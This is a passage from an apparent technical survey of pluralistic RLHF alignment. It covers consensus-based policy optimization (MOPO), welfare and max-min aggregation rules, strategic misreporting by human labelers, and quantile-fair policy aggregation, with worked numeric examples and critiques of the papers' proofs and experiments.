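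Xiong and Singh's method also covers their second goal, combining the groups' distances instead of looking for consensus. For the malfare objective with $q = 1$, a Frank–Wolfe step projects the average onto each group's target set separately and sums the gaps, each multiplied by that group's $\zeta_n$. A group that is already satisfied adds nothing to the sum. The rest of the round stays the same.

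### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Xiong and Singh prove one guarantee for offline training, where the developer has a fixed set of comparisons, and another for online training, where the algorithm collects new comparisons as it trains. Both bound the excess distance, which is the final policy's distance from the intersection minus the smallest distance any policy can achieve. The bound shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

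Their argument doesn't assume that any policy satisfies every group. A short derivation for the case where the rewards are known exactly shows why it doesn't have to. Let $d_t$ be the distance from $\bar V_t$ to the intersection and $d^*$ the smallest distance that any policy achieves. Let $S^*$ be the reward vector of a policy that achieves it, and $w^*$ the acceptable vector closest to $S^*$. The new policy does at least as well as $S^*$ in the direction of the gap. Because the intersection is convex, $w^*$ lies at least as far along that direction as $\Pi_t$ does, and $S^*$ is only $d^*$ away from $w^*$. Therefore

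$$g_t\cdot\big(\Pi_t - S(\pi_{t+1})\big) \;\le\; d_t\, d^*.$$

Now let $D$ be an upper bound on the distance between any policy's reward vector and the projections that the algorithm uses. Working out the distance from the new average to $\Pi_t$ gives

$$\big((t+1)\,d_{t+1}\big)^2 \;\le\; (t\,d_t)^2 + 2t\,d_t\,d^* + D^2,$$

and by induction

$$d_T \;\le\; d^* + \frac{D}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

If some policy satisfies every group, $d^*$ is zero and the running average approaches the intersection, as in Blackwell's theorem. Otherwise, the average approaches the smallest achievable distance. MOPO avoids the runaway multipliers of constrained RLHF by rescaling the weights to sum to one in every round, so the KL penalty keeps its full strength however badly the demands conflict.

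The final policy can draw one of the $T$ policies at random for each prompt. This mixture does at least as well on every objective as the average of the separate reward vectors, so the bound also holds for it.

A developer can also use the third step to check progress. If $u$ is the gap divided by its length, then

$$d^* \;\ge\; u\cdot\big(\Pi_t - S(\pi_{t+1})\big).$$

In the table, the weights after round 2 lead to C. The right-hand side is then 0.141, which proves that no policy can get closer than that. The algorithm produces this lower bound as a by-product, long before the running average settles. If the bound is positive, full consensus is impossible. If it is close to the current distance, further rounds won't help much.

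When the true rewards are unknown, these statements apply to the estimated ones. If every entry of every policy's estimated reward vector is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, estimation error can add up to $2\varepsilon\sqrt{m}$ to the final excess, where $m$ is the number of objectives. With two objectives and errors of 0.05, that is 0.14, as large as the unavoidable distance in the lock example. More rounds don't reduce this part of the excess. Reward estimates from offline data are most likely to be wrong for responses that annotators rarely compared, and a consensus policy may depend on those responses. Online training can collect the missing comparisons, but this requires new annotation.

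### Replacing training with a formula

As described so far, MOPO would require a full RLHF run in every round. The practical version trains one policy per objective. Whenever the weights change, it combines these policies with the product formula, which multiplies their probabilities. Xiong and Singh call this algorithm "nearly training-free" once the separate policies exist.

A designer can therefore change a group's threshold or exponent and recompute the consensus policy without retraining a model. Earlier methods with non-linear aggregation required retraining after such a change. For designers who don't want to commit to one exponent, Shapira and colleagues describe a related project that builds a small portfolio of policies, so that for each of a wide range of aggregation rules, at least one policy is nearly optimal.

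The main algorithm can also run without separate reward models. The closed form for the best policy gives each objective's reward as $\beta\log(\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Fixing the average reward under a baseline model determines that term's average over prompts, which is enough to compute the reward vector.

*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) also combines existing single-objective policies log-linearly instead of aligning a new model from scratch. It describes training on several reward models as computationally demanding and unstable. Either method moves some of the computation from training to use. To combine three policies, the developer has to keep all three models and run each one for every token.

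### Averaging the weights instead of the policies

The practical version of MOPO also averages the directions from all the rounds and uses the single policy for the averaged weights, instead of keeping every round's policy and drawing one at random.

In the lock example, averaging the weights works better than the original. The seven rounds in the table used weights of (1, 0) once, (0.2, 0.8) once and (0.5, 0.5) five times, which average to (0.53, 0.47). The best policy for those weights always gives C, so it is already at the minimum distance of 0.141, while the average of the seven reward vectors is still at 0.182. Averaging the weights also does better with a KL penalty, as in the earlier comparison between changing the weights and mixing the policies.

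Averaging the weights can fail when the frontier has straight edges. When $\beta$ is zero, A and C tie under the only weights that make the coin toss between them optimal, so those weights don't determine how often to choose each. Averaging the policies can still find the right proportions.

A positive $\beta$ removes the ties, because each weight vector then has only one best policy. If no policy satisfies every group, the shortest line between the attainable set and the intersection also has a unique direction, and the weights from successive rounds approach it. So the shortcut is sound in this case once the algorithm has run long enough. But when $\beta$ is small, the weights must be very accurate. At $\beta = 0.01$, raising the helpfulness weight from 0.58 to 0.62 multiplies the odds of A against C by about 55.

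Xiong and Singh ran seven iterations with 100 samples. The general bound above is loose after so few rounds. In the lock example, $D$ is about 1.2, so the bound after seven rounds allows an excess of 0.46, while the actual excess of the running average is 0.04. Seven iterations may well be enough with only two or three objectives, but the evidence has to come from the experiments.

Sampling also adds error. If a developer estimated the consensus policy's average helpfulness from 100 responses in the lock example with $\beta = 0.1$, the standard error would be about 0.03. An error of this size matters little in the first round, when the gap is large, but close to the intersection it can reverse the sign of the estimated gap and so change the next round's weights.

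### The error from combining token by token

The product formula applies to whole responses, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To sample exactly from the product, a decoder would have to add up the probabilities of every possible continuation before choosing each token. In practice, decoders multiply only the policies' probabilities for the next token and rescale the results to sum to one. *Metropolis–Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) analyses the resulting error.

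Their smallest example has two policies with equal weights, and every response has two tokens. Both policies choose the first opening with probability 3/8 and the second with probability 5/8. After the first opening, both choose evenly between two endings. After the second, each policy chooses a different ending 90% of the time. The product over whole responses gives all four responses the same probability, so each opening should appear half the time. The token-by-token decoder chooses the second opening 5/8 of the time because it uses only the first-token probabilities, which are the same for both policies.

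The decoder therefore favours openings after which the policies diverge. This error is unfortunate for a consensus policy because it can take probability away from responses, such as C, that are acceptable under all the policies.

If each policy is exactly optimal for its own objective and all of them have the same reference model and $\beta$, the loss in weighted score is $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the decoder's output from the correct product. In the two-token example the divergence is about 0.03, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is about 0.003. If every round of MOPO loses at most $\eta$ in this way, the derivation above still holds, with up to $\eta\sqrt{m}$ added to the final distance. But the divergence can grow with the length of the response. If the policies are not exactly optimal, even the correct product may differ from the best policy for the weights.

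Kurennoy and colleagues study a correction that needs no further training. The decoder generates several complete responses and records how much disagreement between the policies accumulated over each. It starts with the first response and considers the others in turn. It always moves to a response with less accumulated disagreement than the current one, and moves to one with more with a probability that depends on the difference. In the two-token example, one extra response lowers the share of the second opening from 62.5% to 53.1%.

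They prove that, for any number of responses, this procedure gets at least as close to the correct product as the common alternative of picking one response at random in proportion to its importance weight. They tested it on artificial problems with three policies and a vocabulary of four tokens, small enough to compute every probability. The first extra response removed about 70–95% of the average error. In three of the five settings, nine responses with this procedure beat 51 with the alternative.

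Long responses remain difficult, because neither procedure can select a response that the decoder never proposed. If a response consists of many independent repetitions of the two-token example, the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with its length. By their formula, a thousand repetitions would take around $10^{14}$ candidates just to bring the total variation error, which runs from 0 to 1, down to about one half. Real policies may disagree far less per token than these two, especially if a KL penalty has kept them close to the same reference model. In that regime the correction works best, since each extra response reduces the order of the error. (Kurennoy and colleagues also use the term "consensus objective", but for closeness to the supplied policies. It involves no groups or thresholds.)

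MOPO is partly protected against this error because it can measure the rewards of the responses that the decoder produces, and the running average then reflects the decoder's actual performance. The lower bound on $d^*$ is not protected, because it assumes that the new policy is the best one for its weights. If the decoder doesn't produce that policy, the calculation can wrongly indicate that consensus is impossible when a better decoder would reach it.

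### The two-group experiments

Xiong and Singh tested the practical version with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data on Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023. Three reward models scored the responses, one for each objective. In the multi-group experiments, two groups had to share one policy.

The two groups had the same weight vector and differed only in their exponents and thresholds. The experiments therefore don't include one group that cares mostly about helpfulness and another that cares mostly about harmlessness, which is the conflict that motivates the multi-group framework.

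Groups with the same weights can still conflict. In the lock example with $\beta = 0$, suppose both groups have weights (0.8, 0.2). One uses the weighted average and demands at least 0.7, and the other uses only the lowest entry and demands at least 0.5. A mix of A and C must choose A at least half the time to satisfy the first group, but at most a sixth of the time to satisfy the second. Adding B doesn't help, so no policy satisfies both. An experiment with shared weights could therefore test consensus if both thresholds were high enough.

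In the experiment on harmlessness and helpfulness, the second group's threshold was zero. A power mean of non-negative scores is never below zero, whatever the exponent, so that group accepted every non-negative reward vector. The first group's target set already excluded negative scores, so the intersection of the two sets was the first group's target set, and the algorithm was solving a one-group problem.

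The scores fit this reading, since they are almost equal to those that Xiong and Singh report for one group on the same two objectives. The comparison can't show how much the first group loses when the policy must also satisfy a second group, because the second group asked for nothing beyond what the first group's target set already required. The small differences between the scores are more useful as a rough indication of how much scores vary when the target stays the same.

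A max-min variant scored best in some of the multi-group comparisons, so the consensus version was not uniformly better even on these mild problems. The results come without random seeds or error bars, so they can't establish which of two methods is better when their scores are close. A max-min rule and the consensus objective also optimize different things, so either can score higher on a measure that favors it.

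The experiments support the narrower claim that the practical algorithm runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, handles non-linear aggregation, and produces a policy without retraining for each new set of weights. For a single group, that is most of what a developer would want to know. For several groups, the convergence theorems still apply because the intersection of the target sets is also convex, and there is little reason to expect the algorithm to fail when the weights conflict. But these scores don't show how far real groups with conflicting priorities would fall short of their thresholds, or how close seven iterations would come to the best possible compromise between them.

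A more informative test would give the groups opposed weights and set each threshold near the group's own best score. It would then report each group's score under the consensus policy, its own favourite policy and the other group's favourite. It should also report the lower bound on the distance, because without it a reader can't tell whether a shortfall comes from the groups' demands or from the algorithm.

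These details come from the version of the paper that Xiong and Singh posted on 24 February 2025. The abstract of the version published that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning contains the same main claims: the guarantees improve with the number of rounds, the method supports several groups, and it needs little or no further training once each objective has its own policy. Shapira and colleagues describe the method similarly in their overview and add no multi-group experiment.

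## Choosing a compromise when the demands cannot all be met

When a certificate of failure shows that no policy meets every group's threshold, the developer may still have to release a model, and can use any of five rules to choose a policy. In the lock example with $\beta = 0$ and thresholds of 0.7, all five lead to the policy that always gives C (the explanation with a locksmith), which is worth 0.6 to each group. They give the same result because C happens to suit both groups equally well.

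Suppose the model can't produce C. Its best middle answer is D, which explains how to open the door but leaves out some steps. D scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.35 for harmlessness, so it is worth 0.63 to group 1 and 0.42 to group 2. The rules now differ on how often to replace D with B (declining).

| Rule | What it looks for | Share of B | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | highest average score | 0% | 0.63 | 0.42 |
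| Nash | highest product of scores | 18% | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Malfare, $q = 1$ | smallest sum of squared distances | 23% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Consensus | smallest distance to the intersection | 25% | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Max-min | highest minimum score | 26% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

In a switch from D to B, group 1 loses 0.43 and group 2 gains only 0.38, so the utilitarian rule never makes the switch. The other rules allow some loss in the total to narrow the gap between the groups.

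### Average, product and minimum

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies the utilitarian, Nash and max-min rules for training one policy on feedback from several parties. All three belong to the power-mean family, here applied to the groups' scores with equal weights. The utilitarian rule uses the average, the Nash rule uses the geometric mean (which ranks policies in the same order as the product), and the max-min rule uses the minimum. Cousins's axioms apply directly here.

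The utilitarian rule treats a gain of 0.1 as equally valuable whoever receives it. It is also the only rule in the family for which adding a constant to one group's rewards never changes the choice. This is an advantage because comparisons don't determine the zero point of each group's rewards. However, the average can be high even when one group's score is very low. If C is available again, every user counts equally, and group 1 makes up more than two thirds of users, the utilitarian choice is A (full instructions), which leaves group 2 with 0.2.

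The result also depends on the units of each group's rewards. Doubling group 1's rewards makes A and C tie, and multiplying them by more than two makes A win. In the Bradley–Terry model, larger rewards mean more consistent choices, so a group whose members choose more consistently has more influence on the average.

Under the Nash rule, a 1% gain for one group makes up for a loss of about 1% for another. It is the only rule in the family whose choice doesn't depend on the units of each group's scores, and with positive scores that choice is always Pareto optimal. But the choice depends on the zero point. Adding 1 to every reward in the example with D cuts B's share from 18% to 3%. Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to all rewards to keep them positive, and they note that a different constant may lead to a different policy.

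Nash bargaining avoids this dependence by multiplying the groups' gains over a fallback instead of their scores, but the developer has to choose the fallback. Suppose it is a reference model that gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, which is worth 0.64 to group 1 and 0.40 to group 2. With C available and $\beta = 0$, bargaining raises these values to 0.67 and 0.46, so group 1 keeps most of the advantage it had under the reference model.

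The max-min rule judges a policy by its worst-off group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) takes the rule from the egalitarian principle in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. It protects small groups because their size doesn't affect the result. For the same reason, even a small group can control the model if it gives everything low scores. For example, adding a third group whose reward function values A at 0.1, B at 0.3 and C at 0.2 changes the max-min policy to giving B 80% of the time and C otherwise. The third group's score rises from 0.20 to 0.28, and group 1's falls from 0.60 to 0.28. Preference comparisons can't determine whether the third group is really that badly served or its rewards just have a lower zero point.

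Zhong and colleagues prove error bounds that shrink at the same rate for all three rules as the amount of data grows. That rate gives little statistical reason to prefer one rule to another, so the choice is mainly about values. Their proof assumes that feedback is honest, that the party behind each comparison is known, that rewards are linear with shared structure, and that the comparisons cover the relevant responses well. The last condition is demanding for max-min, which relies on accurate data about whichever group is worst off.

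### Using the groups' demands

The three welfare rules ignore how much each group demands. Suppose D is again the best middle answer and group 1 still demands 0.7, but group 2 would accept 0.4. Max-min gives each group 0.52 whatever the demands are. The consensus objective gives 0.67 to group 1 and 0.37 to group 2, so each group falls short by 0.03.

The consensus objective is meant to find a policy that satisfies every group or, if none exists, one that comes as close as possible. Xiong and Singh say that "poll theory" motivated it, but they don't derive it from axioms as they do the power mean. The consensus objective measures a single distance to a point that would satisfy every group, so it has no separate term for each group and sets no limit on how unevenly the groups share the shortfall.

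Malfare has a term for each group. With $q = 1$, squaring the distances makes one large shortfall count more than two small ones with the same total. A larger $q$ gives more protection to the group furthest from its target but weakens the convergence guarantee. Xiong and Singh prove an error bound that shrinks as $T^{-1/(2q)}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Halving the bound takes about four times as many rounds at $q = 1$ and about sixteen times at $q = 2$.

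### Overstating a demand pays

If the compromise depends on what groups demand, they have a reason to demand more than they need. In the original example with C and $\beta = 0$, when both groups demand 0.7, C is the attainable point nearest to the corner of the intersection, at a distance of 0.141.

Now group 1 claims to need 0.8. The new corner is where both demands hold exactly:

$$0.8z_1 + 0.2z_2 = 0.8, \qquad 0.2z_1 + 0.8z_2 = 0.7,$$

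which gives about (0.833, 0.667). The frontier between C and A lies on the line $3z_1 + 2z_2 = 3$. The nearest point on it to the new corner is about (0.641, 0.538), and the policy that reaches it gives A about 10% of the time and C otherwise. Group 1 now gets 0.621 and group 2 gets 0.559. By overstating its demand, group 1 gains 0.021 and costs group 2 0.041.

Because the frontier has a kink at C, small exaggerations don't change the result, and C stays nearest until group 1's threshold passes about 0.727. Rejecting thresholds that a group couldn't reach even with its own model wouldn't stop group 1 from claiming 0.8, because that is exactly what it gets from A. If group 2 responds by claiming 0.8 as well, C is the nearest point again. Neither group has gained, but the designer can no longer tell from the thresholds what either group needs.

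Malfare with $q = 1$ and equal group weights still selects C when group 1 claims a threshold of 0.8. The claimed shortfalls at C are 0.2 for group 1 and 0.1 for group 2, and moving towards A adds two units to group 2's shortfall for each unit it takes off group 1's. Because the distances are squared, a small change in a shortfall counts in proportion to that shortfall's size, so the two effects cancel at C. But if the honest thresholds are 0.65 and group 1 claims 0.8, malfare also moves to a policy that gives A 10% of the time. Malfare is easier to exploit when $q$ is larger. With thresholds of 0.8 and 0.7, the result approaches 0.633 for group 1 and 0.533 for group 2 as $q$ grows.

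Max-min doesn't use thresholds, so overstating one doesn't move it from C. But if the developer learns each group's rewards separately, lowering group 1's zero point by 0.1 has the same effect as raising its threshold by 0.1, and max-min then also gives 0.633 and 0.533.

A designer can remove part of the incentive by setting one threshold for everyone. With $p = 1$ and a common threshold of 0.7, both groups' boundary lines pass through (0.7, 0.7) whatever their weights are. In this example, group 1 can't gain by exaggerating how much it cares about helpfulness, though it can under the utilitarian rule. Suppose group 1 makes up 60% of users. With honest weights, the utilitarian rule picks C, but if group 1 claims to care only about helpfulness, the rule picks A. Group 1's score then rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and group 2's falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

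### Strategic feedback in RLHF

In most RLHF systems, people compare responses and never state a weight or a threshold, but they can still misreport their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models a labeler who chooses a reward function, possibly a false one, and answers every comparison as someone with that reward function would. A training method is strategyproof if honest answers are at least as good for the labeler as dishonest ones, whatever the other labelers do.

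They prove that neither Zhong and colleagues' utilitarian method nor MaxMin-RLHF is strategyproof. Their example for MaxMin-RLHF has two responses, scored on two qualities. The first response scores (0.5, 0.5) and the second scores (0.75, 0). Labeler 1 cares only about the first quality, and labeler 2 cares about both equally. With honest feedback, max-min picks the first response, which is worth 0.5 to each labeler. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second quality as much as they like the first, the first response appears to be worth nothing to them. Max-min then switches to the second response, whose true value is 0.75 to labeler 1 and 0.375 to labeler 2.

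If the policy can randomise, labeler 1 still gains from lying, but less. The policy gives the second response 57% of the time, and labeler 1 gets 0.64. The lie also requires a negative weight, which Xiong and Singh's framework does not allow.

A single strategic labeler can do far more damage under the utilitarian method. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' worst case, the labeler slightly prefers one response and pretends to care strongly about a feature that is prominent in it but matters to nobody. The method then picks that response, although it is worth almost nothing to anyone.

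With $k$ labelers, any strategyproof method, meaning one where no labeler can gain by misreporting their preferences, achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that when at least three outcomes are possible, the only strategyproof deterministic voting rule is to let one fixed voter decide. Suppose every labeler has a different favourite worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and everyone shares a second choice worth nearly 1. The second choice is worth nearly $k$ in total, but the deciding labeler's favourite is worth only 1.

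To get around this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and take the median of the labelers' estimated weights on each feature. A labeler whose weight is already above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating. With finite data, the method is approximately strategyproof, and it approaches the utilitarian optimum as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow.

However, the restriction requires that policies can set each feature's average independently, so that the attainable averages fill a box. If helpfulness and harmlessness worked like that, one policy could score the maximum on both, and it would be optimal for every group with non-negative weights. The guarantee therefore covers people who disagree about whether more of something, such as verbosity, is good, but not a trade-off like the one in the lock example.

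*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) traces the opportunity to manipulate RLHF to inconsistency in labelers' choices. If labelers always choose the response they rank higher, they can lie about which response is better but not about how strongly they prefer it, and RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that votes on one issue at a time. Real labelers choose less consistently, so they can also misreport the strength of their preferences.

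Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use payments instead. Labelers report a probability for each answer, and the developer charges them so that honest reporting is their best option, as honest bidding is in some auctions. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that developers should design incentives, sampling and the aggregation rule to withstand manipulation.

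These results are about labelers who understand the rule and care about the outcome, so they are not evidence that paid annotators behave this way. Organised groups that negotiate thresholds directly with a developer seem more likely to do so.

### The worst objective and the worst-off group

Xiong and Singh connect the consensus objective to max-min for the case where groups look only at their lowest objective ($p = -\infty$). Let $c^*$ be the highest value that the lowest entry of $S(\pi)$ can reach. If all groups use $p = -\infty$, this is the highest common threshold. Their Theorem 3.3 says that if $\pi$ is the policy nearest to the target set with threshold $c$, then

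$$\min_i S_i(\pi) \;\ge\; c^* - (\sqrt{m}+1)\,|c^* - c|.$$

The proof starts from the max-min policy. Raising every entry of its vector by $|c - c^*|$ puts the vector in the target set, so the policy nearest that set is at most $\sqrt{m}\,|c - c^*|$ from it. None of that policy's entries can fall short of $c$ by more than this distance. With two objectives, setting the threshold 0.01 away from $c^*$ leaves the worst objective at most about 0.024 below $c^*$.

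The theorem is therefore useful only if the threshold is close to $c^*$. In the lock example, $c^*$ is 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, an even mixture of A and B is at distance zero, although its lowest entry is 0.5 and C's is 0.6.

Xiong and Singh also compared their method with max-min RLHF on Llama 2 7B. The lower of the two scores was better under max-min RLHF for harmlessness and humour (1.15 against 1.10, with a threshold of 1.5), and better under their method for harmlessness and helpfulness (0.03 against −0.14, with a threshold of 0.5).

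The theorem concerns the worst objective, while MaxMin-RLHF protects the worst-off group, and the two criteria can select different policies. Suppose two groups weight two objectives (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3). Max-min over objectives picks C, which is worth 0.6 to each group. Max-min over groups picks A, which is worth 0.9 to the first group and 0.7 to the second, so both are better off than under C. The two criteria agree when each objective has a group that cares only about that objective.

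For groups with $p = 1$, suppose the designer gives every group the same threshold and sets it to the highest value that some policy can meet for all of them. Then a policy is at distance zero exactly when it is a max-min policy over groups.

### Pooling as a compromise

A developer who pools everyone's comparisons to fit one reward also ends up with a compromise, without choosing a rule. This pooled training approximates the Borda count, and Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over those backed by a narrower majority. With an even split between the groups in the lock example, pooling does find C.

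Fitting one reward to everyone's pooled comparisons doesn't always find the compromise. Zhong and colleagues give an example with three options. Half the population values them at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. The pooled comparisons are all 50–50, so the fitted reward is the same for all three options. A developer who records who made each comparison can use the Nash or max-min rule to pick the middle option, which everyone values at 0.5. This result depends on their restriction to deterministic policies, because a coin toss between the extremes is also worth 0.5 to each half on average.

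In a simulation, Zhong and colleagues divided 24 parties into three equal clusters. Both pooled methods still chose clearly worse policies as the data grew, even when every party had the same weight. Their Nash method did better than the pooled policy that weighted every comparison equally, on the average and the minimum as well as on the product it was maximising.

### The impossibility theorem for one pooled reward

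Chakraborty and colleagues set out to prove that pooling must fail some groups. Let $F_u(\pi)$ be group $u$'s expected reward minus the KL penalty, $\pi_u$ the best policy for that group alone, and $\pi_{\text{RLHF}}$ the best policy for the pooled reward. The group's alignment gap is what it loses from pooling compared with having its own model:

$$\text{Gap}_u = F_u(\pi_u) - F_u(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}).$$

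The theorem gives a lower bound:

$$\text{Gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\big(1-\eta(u)\big)\,\epsilon\,\lambda_\psi}{64\,D^2 L_\pi\,\beta^2}.$$

- $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the feedback. The bound grows as the share shrinks.
- $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group is. Take another group $j$ and compare choice probabilities using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Then $\epsilon$ is how much further group $u$ is from $j$ than any other group is. The theorem requires it to be positive. With only two groups, it is the distance between them.
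- $D$ is the largest size of the feature vectors that describe responses, and $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix. If $\lambda_\psi$ is zero, some differences between reward functions have no effect on any response, and the bound is zero.
- $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, and $L_\pi$ is one divided by the smallest probability that the policies give any response.

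When rewards are bounded, the bound cannot grow without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, even though it seems to. This is because a small $\beta$ also makes some responses extremely unlikely, which makes $L_\pi$ very large.

The proof begins with the pooled reward, which with unlimited data reproduces the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by their shares. Group $u$'s own probabilities therefore differ from the pooled ones by at least $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$, so its reward parameters must differ from the pooled ones by at least $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))/4D$. Different rewards lead to different best policies, which lowers the group's score.

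The last step contains errors. It squares the difference in reward parameters but leaves $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ unsquared. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a 20% share, that factor should be 0.0064 instead of 0.08. The proof also sets the curvature of the objective to 1, although it is proportional to $\beta$. These mistakes affect the size of the bound more than the main conclusion, because the gap has an exact formula:

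$$\text{Gap}_u = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_u(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

It is positive whenever the pooled policy differs from the group's own best policy.

Pooled training can't give a distinctive group everything its own model would, but a single policy may still be able to serve all the groups. In the lock example with $\beta = 0.1$, a uniform reference model and an even split, pooling leaves each group with a gap of 0.158. No policy can make both gaps smaller, so the conflict between the groups causes essentially all of the loss. The pooled policy would still satisfy both groups if each had a threshold of 0.54.

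When group 1 supplies 90% of the comparisons, pooling leaves a gap of 0.003 for group 1 and 0.48 for group 2. Another policy has a gap of 0.158 for each group, but pooling does not select it, so a different rule would help the minority a great deal. The theorem gives a positive bound in both cases, so a developer needs the feasibility test to find out whether a better compromise exists.

### The MaxMin-RLHF experiments

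Chakraborty and colleagues propose learning a separate reward model for each group and training the policy for whichever group is currently worst off. Developers often don't know who belongs to which group, so the method infers membership by assigning each user to the reward model that best explains their choices, refitting the models, and repeating.

The MaxMin-RLHF experiments used models that are now old and small. In one experiment, GPT-2 wrote film reviews. A simulated majority, which supplied 80% of the feedback, preferred positive reviews, and a simulated minority preferred short ones. Training on the pooled feedback produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so the minority's loss under pooling was avoidable.

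The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the users. One group wanted answers a primary school pupil could easily follow, and the other wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. When the groups were equal in size, the pooled reward model predicted their choices correctly 67% and 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

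The researchers then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B from each group's point of view. The MaxMin-RLHF policy won 57.5% of comparisons for the first group and 60% for the second. The policy from pooled training at ten to one won 55% and 45%. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. However, the minority did worse under the ten-to-one pooled policy in all three pairs of groups tested.

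One model can have a win rate above 50% with both the pupil and the PhD student, because this only requires each group to prefer it to the original model. The language-model experiments did not include a model trained for one group alone, so they don't measure the alignment gap in the theorem or show how much each group gave up for the compromise.

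## Standards that do not depend on reward scales: ranks and pairwise wins

Reward thresholds and the max-min rule both use the reward values as given, including their zero point, which preference comparisons do not determine. The choice of zero point can determine which policy looks like the fair compromise.

Xiong and Singh fix the offset of each group's rewards by giving a baseline policy the same constant average on every objective, so the result depends on the baseline even when the people, their comparisons and the responses stay the same. In the lock example, with $\beta = 0$, if the baseline gives A (full instructions), B (declining) and C (an explanation and a locksmith) equally often and the constant is 0.533, the rewards are the ones in the original table and C is the max-min choice. If the baseline is instead an older model that always gives A, and the constant is 1, the rewards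 become (1, 1) for A, (0, 2) for B and (0.6, 1.6) for C. Always giving A is then worth 1 to each group, and every other policy is worth less to group 1, so the max-min rule picks A. With a baseline that always gives B, it would pick B.

A designer can avoid part of this problem by tying each threshold to a specific response. If a group asks for a response "at least as good as C", moving the zero point of its reward scale shifts the threshold and C's reward by the same amount.

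The units are harder to fix, since a group can have larger rewards just because its members choose more consistently. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) look for rules that give the same answer after multiplying one group's rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them. They note that economists and philosophers have long doubted whether anyone can compare the strength of different people's preferences, because there is no common scale.

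### Ranking a policy among all policies

Their main idea is to replace a group's score for a policy with the policy's rank. Because there are infinitely many policies, they measure rank by volume. In the lock example a policy is a point in a triangle whose corners are "always A", "always B" and "always C". A policy $\pi$ is $q$-quantile fair if, for every group $n$,

$$\mathrm{vol}\{\pi' : u_n(\pi') \le u_n(\pi)\} \;\ge\; q\cdot \mathrm{vol}\{\text{all policies}\}.$$

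In other words, every group likes $\pi$ at least as much as a fraction $q$ of all policies. Group 1 likes C at least as much as any policy that gives A at most twice as often as B, and those policies fill two thirds of the triangle. The same holds for group 2 with A and B swapped, so C is 2/3-quantile fair. No other policy does as well, because a higher rank for both groups would require a score above 0.6 for both.

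Some $q$ is always attainable, however many groups there are and whatever they want. The proof uses the centroid, the balance point of the set of policies. If a group's score is linear in the policy's probabilities, the policies that it likes no better than the centroid fill everything on one side of a flat cut through that point. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that, in $d$ dimensions, each side of such a cut contains at least

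$$\Big(\frac{d}{d+1}\Big)^d \;\ge\; \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.368$$

of the volume of a convex body. The extreme case is a cone cut parallel to its base. The centroid lies $1/(d+1)$ of the way up from the base, so the piece with the tip is a copy of the whole cone shrunk by a factor of $d/(d+1)$. All the groups' cuts pass through the same centroid, so this one policy gives every group a rank of at least $1/e$.

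With three responses, $d$ is 2 and the guarantee is 4/9. The centroid, which gives each response a third of the time, has a rank of 0.46 for both groups, just above the guarantee and well below C's 0.67. The argument also covers a KL penalty or an exponent below 1, because these make a group's score concave, and the policies that the group likes no better than the centroid then include all the policies on one side of a flat cut.

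No higher guarantee is possible. Suppose there are $\ell$ responses and $\ell$ groups, and each group objects to a different response and is indifferent between the rest. Any policy gives some response at least $1/\ell$ of the time. The policies that the objecting group likes no better are those that give that response at least as often, and they fill at most $\big((\ell-1)/\ell\big)^{\ell-1}$ of the volume, which equals Grünbaum's bound. In the version Alamdari and colleagues print, each group instead wants one response. That version doesn't prove the point, because with three responses the equal mixture has a rank of 5/9 for every group, above the bound of 4/9. The example here reverses their rewards, which repairs the proof.

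The policy with the highest $q$ can be found by trying a value of $q$, computing the score a policy needs to reach that rank for each group, and checking whether one policy reaches all of these scores. This is the earlier feasibility test with thresholds set by ranks instead of by the groups. In the lock example, the threshold for each group is 0.546 at $q = 1/2$ and 0.6 at $q = 2/3$.

A group can still gain by misreporting its rewards, though it gains little in the lock example. If group 1 claims to care only about helpfulness, C's rank for that group falls from 0.67 to 0.60, the best policy gives A about 3% of the time, and group 1's true score rises by 0.006. Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that no reasonable rule of this kind is fully strategyproof.

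### Vetoes and approvals

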